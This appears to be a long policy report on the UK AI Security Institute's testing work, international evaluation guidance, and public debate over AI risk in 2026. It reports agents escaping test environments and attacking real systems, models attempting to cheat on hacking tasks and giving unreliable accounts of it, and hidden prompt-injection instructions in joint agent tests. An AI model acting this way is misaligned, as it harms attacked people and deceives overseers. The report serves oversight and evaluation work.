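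Staff first had models review the source code. This was easy to set up and produced the most reports of serious faults, but many of the faults were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time overall. Letting an agent attack the running system gave more reliable results, as did having a security specialist guide a model and approve each action.

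Both methods found a fault that let an ordinary user reach other users' data through a chain of five steps. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model time, not counting staff costs.

The institute fixed this fault and several others, so this protection is in use, though on a small scale. During the exercise, a basic commercial alert system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. Slow detection was also part of the problem in the institute's own incident later that month.

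The same approach should help other organisations, because every model in the exercise found something worth fixing. But they need engineers who can check the reports and make the repairs. UK AISI has also planned research on which organisations are most vulnerable, and on giving defenders earlier or wider access to powerful models than attackers get.

### AI-generated child abuse imagery

The institute also works on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is already widespread. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material online, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. Some of this material uses the likenesses of real children, and police have to work out which images show a child who is in danger now.

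In December 2025 the institute and Thorn, an American child protection nonprofit, published a safety protocol for developers and for the websites that host models. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the protocol covers model design, monitoring, access limits and responses to misuse. Organisations can use the protocol now, but it is voluntary. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect abuse material reliably in training data.

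Testing these safeguards is unusually difficult because creating the material is a crime even for researchers, so developers have had to rely on indirect tests. In November 2025 the UK government announced a plan to let approved developers and child protection bodies test models directly under strict conditions (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The institute helped shape the proposal and agreed to work with the Home Office on rules to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was pursuing the change through its Crime and Policing Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

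Direct testing would help developers fix a model before release. It would help less with open-weight models that offenders alter and run on their own computers, so the institute is also studying how people make and exchange the images and where others could intervene.

### Grants for resilience in society

Some protections prepare the people and organisations around a model instead of changing the model itself. For instance, a hospital can limit the damage from a faulty model if its doctors know when to overrule it. In April 2025 AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on such protections, chosen from more than 300 applications. The grants total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's funding.

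One of the projects, by the company Newton's Tree, concerns the oversight of language models in clinical care. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute are studying how AI-generated falsehoods could lead to public disorder after an attack or other security incident. The University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre is working on the use of AI in dangerous industries. Other grants cover finance, courts, telecommunications and the effect of automation on workers' skills.

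These are seed grants for early research. The institute expected useful findings within about a year, but a hospital or regulator would still have to turn them into working procedures. Such measures could help no matter which model causes the problem, even if it is an open-weight one.

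## Turning findings into shared methods and standards

The AI Security Institute tries to turn its research into practices, standards and protocols that others can adopt. Usually, an institute first publishes the software for a test, then several institutes try the test together and agree how to run tests of that kind. A standards body may later turn the agreement into a formal standard. By late 2026 many evaluators shared software, but the agreed practice covered only the simpler kinds of test.

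### Inspect and the engineering playbook

The UK institute's main contribution to shared software is Inspect. Suppose a tester wants to know how many of 40 hacking challenges a new model can solve. The tester gives Inspect the challenges, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring. Inspect sends the model a challenge, then runs the model's commands in a sandbox and returns the results until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. Inspect then scores the answer and saves a log of everything the model wrote and did. The tester can repeat the test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name, because Inspect converts each company's format for messages and tool use into a common one.

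AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made Inspect tests in subjects such as coding and reasoning. Apollo Research gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed code. Because so many evaluators use the same program, a single bug could distort all their results, although more people are also looking for bugs.

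Serious testing needs more than this software, and most teams used to build the rest from scratch. In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, which describes five layers of a testing operation. "Evaluate" is the testing framework. "Isolate" covers how to contain a test according to its risk, and "Connect" covers how to record and pay for calls to the companies' models. "Run" is the platform where researchers work, with data and computing power. "Scale" covers using supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models. A researcher can borrow one component, and a government could copy the whole design.

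The playbook came out weeks before agents in the institute's own tests attacked real people, so anyone who copied the first version should also adopt the controls the institute introduced afterwards.

### The joint agent tests

Software lets two institutes run the same test, but they may still disagree about what counts as a good result. The Network looked for such problems in its joint agent tests of July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the Network's ten members. The United States is not listed, although the testers used a version of one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that the American centre had published. The aim was to study methods, so the report identifies the models only by letters.

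Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file contained an attacker's hidden instructions. A third group contained traps, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to post.

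Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools. The larger passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller 23%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were about 99%. The drop suggests that models are less safe as agents, but it overstates the difference because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. The two exercises also used different models and topics.

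The tests did not clearly show whether safeguards are weaker outside English. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but this held for only one of the two models. Each model attempted each of the 156 tasks once per language, so chance alone could move a pass rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

Two other models judged the agents' records, and people then labelled the same records. One judge's labels differed from the human labels in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. For example, when an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but at least one judge counted it as a pass. The judges were usually more lenient than people, so a laboratory that relied on them alone would tend to rate agents as safer than people would. In Mandarin, however, both judges were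 stricter.

People also disagreed with one another. Some tasks had no obvious right answer. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The French institute objected that the instructions asked judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote a version that replaced this question with one about whether the agent's tools had failed.

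Translation also caused problems because the testers had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks. If they changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to score borderline tasks and reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of situation. They also advise evaluators to examine the agent's whole record, since its reasoning can be unsafe even when the outcome is harmless.

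### What the cybersecurity tests found

The UK led the cybersecurity tests. The British, Australian and EU testers gave two other models the 40 professional-level challenges in the Cybench benchmark and the 79 challenges in the InterCode benchmark. They began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Neither changing the instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect, although one model used about 120 times as many tokens on InterCode when a tool was removed. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's InterCode scores by about 39%. The other model's scores hardly changed, perhaps because two of its other settings already limited the randomness.

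Some failures were the testers' fault. In one challenge, agents were told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Agents also failed to download files that anyone could open in a browser. A more capable model might have found a way around such faults, so the faults probably made the weaker models look worse than they were.

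Neither model benefited much from more than a million tokens. Newer models benefit from far more, so if the Network had set a fixed limit based on this finding, the limit would soon have been too low to show what they could do.

### Why two laboratories get different results

*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), covers many reasons why the same test can produce different scores. The table lists the main ones.

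| What differs | How it changes the score | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | It may limit how much text the model can take in, or store the weights less precisely | Name the host and compare a few results with published scores |
| Reasoning effort | A model allowed to reason for longer usually does better | Report the setting |
| Wording of the task | Wording that suits one model may confuse another | Test different wordings and record every change |
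| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability | State whether the safeguards were on |
| Grader | A lenient grader raises the score | Check a sample of the grades against human judgements |
| Combining attempts | Counting one success in ten as a pass gives a higher score than averaging all ten | State the method |

Two runs with the same settings can differ because the host may process requests in different batches. Evaluators therefore need to repeat each question and report the uncertainty.

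Two laboratories that want to compare answers should use the same scoring rules and the same grader. But if they want to know the most that each model can do, they may need to word the task differently for each one, because a single wording could favour one model and lead them to underestimate the other.

People developing a test may be tempted to keep adjusting it until the score looks good. NAAIMES recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the test, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Keeping these groups separate prevents developers from tuning the test to the questions that determine the final score, much as a teacher would not let students practise on the real exam.

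Scoring only the held-back questions makes the result less precise. If an evaluator holds back 25 questions from a benchmark of 100, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for the full set. The percentages in the guidance are therefore a rule of thumb, and evaluators with very large benchmarks can use a smaller share for adjustments.

### The Network's guidance and its new name

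The guidance developed in three steps. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and, according to NIST, reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* followed in February 2026. In July the members met again in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed the guidance.

Three institutes also published papers on questions left open in February, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole product as people use it, instead of only the model inside. Canada recommends publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding details that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. France advises evaluators with little money to work out which decision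 a result could change, then start with quick tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

The guidance mainly helps evaluators who are starting out with existing benchmarks. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It therefore leaves out most of the methods, such as cyber ranges, behind the UK institute's best-known findings. The members plan to work on agents next.

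The narrow subject matches the Network's new name. At the San Diego meeting, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became coordinator, and the membership stayed the same.

The Network now concentrates on how to test models and presents this as a way to build trust and encourage the use of AI. One example in its guidance is a company choosing software to screen job applicants, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The joint tests had already focused more on methods than on results, so the new name partly confirmed an existing direction.

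It probably also made cooperation easier. The American centre had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, and governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much is too much. But a government has to set that limit before it can restrict a model, and the Network's guidance does not help with that.

### The Singapore Consensus

A broader group tried to agree on which problems matter most. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. People from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed, as did people from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Huawei, although China is not in the Network. All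 of them contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

The report names three urgent areas of research:

- preventing misuse and preparing for it, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery
- making open-weight models safer
- developing tests and controls that still work when a model notices a test or tries to undermine oversight

The 2025 edition had three main parts, on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth on society's resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

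A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, make its identity traceable and keep records that others can audit. Before relying on it, they should check that it is ready for use, withstands attacks and stays stable when it works with other agents. While it runs, they should monitor it and be able to interrupt it, and its actions should be understandable and open to human oversight. The evidence for these principles varies and is especially thin for groups of agents.

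Some of the report's science is already out of date. The report describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model, but the later study of protein models showed that retraining can undo it cheaply. Data selection may still be harder to undo than the alternatives, but that would mean the alternatives are very weak.

### Practices for the period before release

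Until recently, most official guidance focused on what a company should do around a model's release. In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. But the escapes of July 2026 happened during tests, and a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it.

On 12 October 2026 the UK institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026). The prime minister had committed in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with suitable transparency. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier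 AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as technical guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate their models.

The paper sets out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, based on three years of testing and on work with partners such as the American centre. The institute wants to develop these practices with companies and others, and is "not seeking to mandate requirements", though it thinks the results could later inform formal standards.

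Four days later, the American agencies published their ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover five stages, from preparation to reporting. Under the practices, organisations should expect agents to find mistakes in the setup, and should start a test only if senior leaders accept the risk. They should plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, according to The Vanguard USA. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights and the test environment for investigators, and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting any agent. They should also report near misses to the government and tell the public where appropriate.

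The agencies defined a "control incident" as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break through the operator's limits. The attack by Mythos 5 on a real software project would fit this definition. If an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed, so the event would normally be a cybersecurity incident instead. The limits can be implicit, so an operator who forgot to forbid something can still have a control incident. If companies use the same definition, outsiders can compare their incident counts, but they will still have to decide which unwritten limits an agent should have understood.

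### The route to formal standards

Guidance becomes a formal standard when a recognised standards body adopts it through an established procedure. Buyers can then require it in contracts, and lawmakers can refer to it in legislation. NIST has long experience with standards, but most of its documents on testing advanced AI are still voluntary guidance or drafts. The table shows where the main efforts stood in early December 2026.

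| Document | Issuing body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Best practices for automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2 | NIST | Draft released for comment by February 2026; the Network's guidance linked to the draft in July |
| Ten practices for incidents in training and testing | NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency | Published 16 October 2026; voluntary |
| Guide to responding to computer security incidents, NIST SP 800-61 | NIST | In use; AI update planned |
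| Guidance on measuring uplift | NIST | Draft; comments due by 22 February 2027 |
| Seoul Statement on AI standards | Three international standards bodies | Issued December 2025; general commitments |

The planned update to SP 800-61 would add AI to guidance that security teams already use. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cyberattacks involving AI systems and another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind the plan. NIST has also started a testbed that evaluates models on hidden data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping the data hidden prevents a model from scoring well because it saw the questions in training.

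The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports that they promised, among other things, to consider social as well as technical questions and to study how standards affect human rights. These commitments cover how to write standards, and a laboratory could not use them to test a model.

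International standards often take years because committees must draft them and national members must approve them. Models improve so quickly that a standard naming particular tasks might be out of date by the time it appears.

The EU's code of practice is a faster way to give testing methods some legal weight. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, measure what they are supposed to measure and apply to real conditions. The code leaves much of the detail open, so evaluators can use the Network's guidance to help show that they meet these requirements.

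### Whether to wait for better measurement

The argument for waiting is that a method should work well before it becomes a standard. In 2024 an *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found no stable scientific consensus, and warned that new safety practices often conflict with established ways of managing risk. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says experts disagree about which risks are most pressing. An early standard could reward companies for passing a poor test and discourage them from looking for a better one.

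Others think the delay is already causing harm. In its November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It says the gaps that need attention include independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On child sexual abuse imagery, they consider the science comparatively mature and see the lack of standardisation and adoption as a bigger obstacle.

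Early standards are easiest to justify for procedures. Even without knowing which score makes a model dangerous, evaluators can keep full logs, report their settings, check that a test is isolated and disclose incidents. The summer's incidents showed that neglecting these basic steps can lead to harm, and the rules would remain useful as models improve.

Danger thresholds are harder to standardise. GovAI's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, a research group's response to draft American guidance on misuse, recommended including thresholds based on what a model can do and asking developers for a safety case before release. A threshold for hacking ability would need a test that different laboratories can run and score in the same way. The Network has not yet agreed on such a test for agents, which are the most relevant systems here.

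## How public discussion of AI danger differs from the institutes' work

The public debate covers a much wider range of worries than the institutes' work on how to grade an agent's records. In the years for which researchers have counted articles, journalists wrote far more about jobs, fake content and privacy than about human extinction, though extinction became much more prominent in September 2026.

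### What the news covers

The broadest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used a language model to find 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories, and one article could fall into several categories.

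| Category | Share of articles | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, emotional harm, loss of human contact |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
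| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risks did. But the language model often disagreed with the human coders, so the researchers left out six other categories where it did badly. One was failures of AI systems, which is close to what the institutes test.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines news coverage of AI's harms in six countries. In American outlets, safety failures and technical limitations appeared in 20.0% of articles about AI's harms, malicious use in 31.1%, and social, economic and environmental harm in 37.3%.

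The articles about malicious use often covered something other than the misuse that the institutes work on. Malicious use was the most common category in right-leaning American outlets, at 43.1%, and their examples included a government using AI to remove conservative views from the internet. Left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories, and very few of their articles mentioned AI helping with biological weapons. In the safety failures category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction, while left-leaning ones tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards.

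The tone of AI coverage also varies by region. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to summarize the lesson of each of 8,924 articles from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The lesson was more often about risk, greed or bias in North American articles than in those from the other regions, and less often about progress or cooperation.

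North American articles on AI draw cautionary lessons more often than those from elsewhere, but this may be due more to the general tone of North American news than to AI. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. In a comparison group of articles not mainly about AI, 41% of the North American articles were negative. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary lessons shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The adjustment may be too large, because articles about harmful AI systems are negative partly due to the harm.

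*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, also found that their coverage was cautious in tone and focused more on current effects than on speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were those who made or sold it.

The two counts by Allaham's team and the one by Piper and Pearman all end in autumn 2024, so they cannot show how much the coverage has changed since.

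### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing problems. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes their complaint about "fearmongering narratives". The fear is that people can only worry about so much, and that stories about extinction leave little concern for present problems.

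Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

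The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for many tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

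The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms, but they do not show what happens after months of such coverage, or how editors and governments divide limited space and money. For example, the Alignment Project has almost seven times the funding of the UK institute's grants for resilience in society, though other parts of government also deal with present harms.

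Some campaigners complained instead that warning about extinction was a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Ten months later, a warning about extinction became one of the most widely seen posts about AI.

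### The autumn 2026 controversy

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The post had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026).

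Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving much the same warning for years. This time, Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before.

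The story lost some detail as it spread. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake.

The debate soon moved to whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also supported a more careful pace. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which President Trump rejected because he wanted the United States to lead the AI race. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Steve Bannon, a Trump ally with very different politics from Sanders, also called for federal action.

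### What people told pollsters

Several polls followed within weeks. Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Ipsos finished a four-day online poll of 1,277 adults for Reuters on 20 September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

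| Poll | What it asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | Should development pause to reduce the risks? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
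| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac University | Which of four options should American AI companies follow? | Slow down 47%, stop until someone can evaluate safety 30% |
| Quinnipiac University | Which worries you more? | People using AI to do harm 52%, AI agents acting by themselves 33% |

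The answers each poll offered affected its results. Nearly half of Politico's respondents wanted a pause when the main alternative was to continue. When Quinnipiac University also offered a slowdown, only 30% wanted to stop. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

Headlines could make the public sound more frightened than it was. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, in which 37% considered the risk significant or the outcome almost certain. That share becomes a majority only when people who saw a "moderate" risk are included. Quinnipiac University's finding that 38% were "very concerned" is a better estimate of how many people were badly worried.

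The wording of a survey question can also push people towards a worried answer. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes. People would have answered yes whether they expected a single case of blackmail or a biological attack.

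Polls do not clearly show how much the controversy changed people's minds. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with samples of this size, that change could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

Concern about AI causing human extinction has grown among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

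People's main worry was also closer to the institutes' work than talk of extinction suggests. Polls by Quinnipiac University and CBS News both found more concern about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting by itself. Institutes spend much of their time testing for such misuse, including cyberattacks and help with weapons.

### The debate and the tests side by side

The table compares the two using Hubinger's estimate and two of the UK institute's results, on the Zero Energy cyber range and on cheating.

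| | Public debate | Institutes' work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will AI kill everyone? | Can this model take control of this simulated network? |
| Time horizon | The next decade | The model as it is now, and when open-weight models might catch up |
| Unit of evidence | One expert's estimate of more than 10%, or the 73% of Americans who are concerned | 12 successes in 12 runs, or cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model |
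| How people state uncertainty | "More than", with no upper limit or method | The number of runs, known faults in the test, and whether a figure is a minimum |
| Audience | Voters, journalists and politicians | Developers, security specialists and ministers |
| What follows from an answer | Slow down, pause or ban development | Fix a safeguard, change a test or install security updates sooner |

Nobody can convert a result like 12 successes in 12 runs into a probability of extinction. That would require estimating how likely a model is to attack without orders, whether it could get past human defenders, and how a series of attacks could kill everyone. The range measures only part of one of these steps. Hubinger's estimate covers all of them, but outsiders can't check it because it came without a calculation.

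Institutes also warn readers against concluding too much from a model's failure. When the first version of Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the AI Security Institute said this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office part of the network.

The public debate and the institutes' work also address different audiences. Forlini complained that Coxon's warning came without advice on what people should do about it. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave organisations a list of things to do. According to Help Net Security, the list included installing security updates within hours instead of days, taking unnecessary systems off the internet, using passkeys and rehearsing the response to an attack. Such advice is more useful to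 a company's security team than an extinction estimate, but it does not help a voter decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Some of the institutes' work relies on theory and forecasts, so its contrast with public discussion is not simply between evidence and opinion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is now robust evidence for some dangers, such as AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers still rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. The UK institute's alignment work is partly about these future dangers. Its staff have also made wrong forecasts, such as that Zero Energy would hold out through 2026.

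### Jobs, copyright and companionship

Jobs are the clearest example of a subject that is prominent in public debate but marginal at the institutes. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports that in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Both increases came months before the autumn controversy. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

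The UK institute has funded some research on automation and workers' skills, but jobs are not one of its six risk areas. A capability test can show that a model writes good legal summaries, but not whether law firms will then hire fewer people or take on more cases. That depends on employers, customers and the law, and labour economists are better placed to study it.

Copyright is even further from the institutes' work. Courts and legislators have to decide whether a company may train a model on a newspaper's articles, and red teams can't answer that question by testing the model. Testers could look for discrimination, but the UK government removed bias from its institute's focus in 2025.

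News articles describe people who find chatbots less fulfilling than human company or who depend on them too much. The UK's AI Security Institute also includes emotional bonds with chatbots in its agenda, but gives them much less attention than security. Over three days in July 2026, for example, it published articles on cheating, on attacking the monitors that AI companies use, and on international testing practice.

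This division of labour is partly deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on risks from the most advanced models and leaves the broader social effects largely to others. But someone who mainly worries about losing their job may reasonably feel that a body with "AI safety" in its name is not addressing their concern.

The institutes also spend much of their time on subjects that rarely reach the public, such as how many tokens a test allows, whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and how to stop an agent from escaping the test environment. Escapes got wide coverage only after agents had got out and attacked real systems.

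### Zero Energy in the headlines

News reports of the Zero Energy result correctly stated the main finding, that two OpenAI models had taken over the simulated network. They differed in which limits of the test they mentioned.

| Limit of the test | Help Net Security | Mathur | The Jakarta Post | Engadget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute had turned off the models' safeguards | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
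| No human defenders responded | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | Yes | Yes, near the start | No | No |
| A Windows protection was off and updates were old | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the headline gives the fastest run |

The four reports conveyed the safeguards caveat best, perhaps because it takes only one sentence to explain. The setup error matters more for interpreting the result, but two of the reports left it out. Engadget wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try", but the error prevented the test from properly measuring the model's ability to break in from outside. Mathur, writing for an Indian newspaper, began with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it, which shows that a general news outlet could explain the problem.

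Two of the reports also discussed the test alongside real attacks. The Jakarta Post mentioned recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. Engadget suggested readers might wonder whether AI attacks, or even "rogue AI", connected recent hacks and outages. Neither offered evidence that the Astra models were involved. The comparison shows why the test matters, but readers could easily think the institute had explained the attacks.

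Some of the alarm came from the institute itself. Its announcement called the rate of progress since April "striking", described the results as a minimum, and said the institute had no evidence that the acceleration would slow. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The technical report described the limits at length, but most reporters are more likely to quote the announcement.

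This emphasis was defensible because the institute wanted companies to improve their defences, and playing down a real jump in ability could have been worse than overstating it. But readers were given two reasons to think the models were stronger than their scores, and could more easily miss the main reason to think the test was too easy.

### The cheating study in the headlines

Coverage of the UK institute's July study of cheating changed its meaning more. AISI reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour had attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also described attempts, but Constantin, in The Next Web, wrote that every model "cheated". The difference is still small, because the institute's definition of cheating covers taking a forbidden shortcut whether or not it works.

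The word "every" could mislead readers more. All five models, which came from two companies, did attempt to cheat, but none did so in more than about one run in seven, as far as the institute's monitor could detect. Both articles gave the rates, but not in their headlines. The institute had again used the dramatic wording before the articles did.

The larger change concerned deception. AISI used "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive anyone, and thought some models might have misunderstood the rules. The models had given unreliable answers about their cheating, but Constantin's introduction said that most "would not admit" they had done anything wrong, which suggests that they knew. CyberScoop went further, writing that the models would deceive their own users to finish a task.

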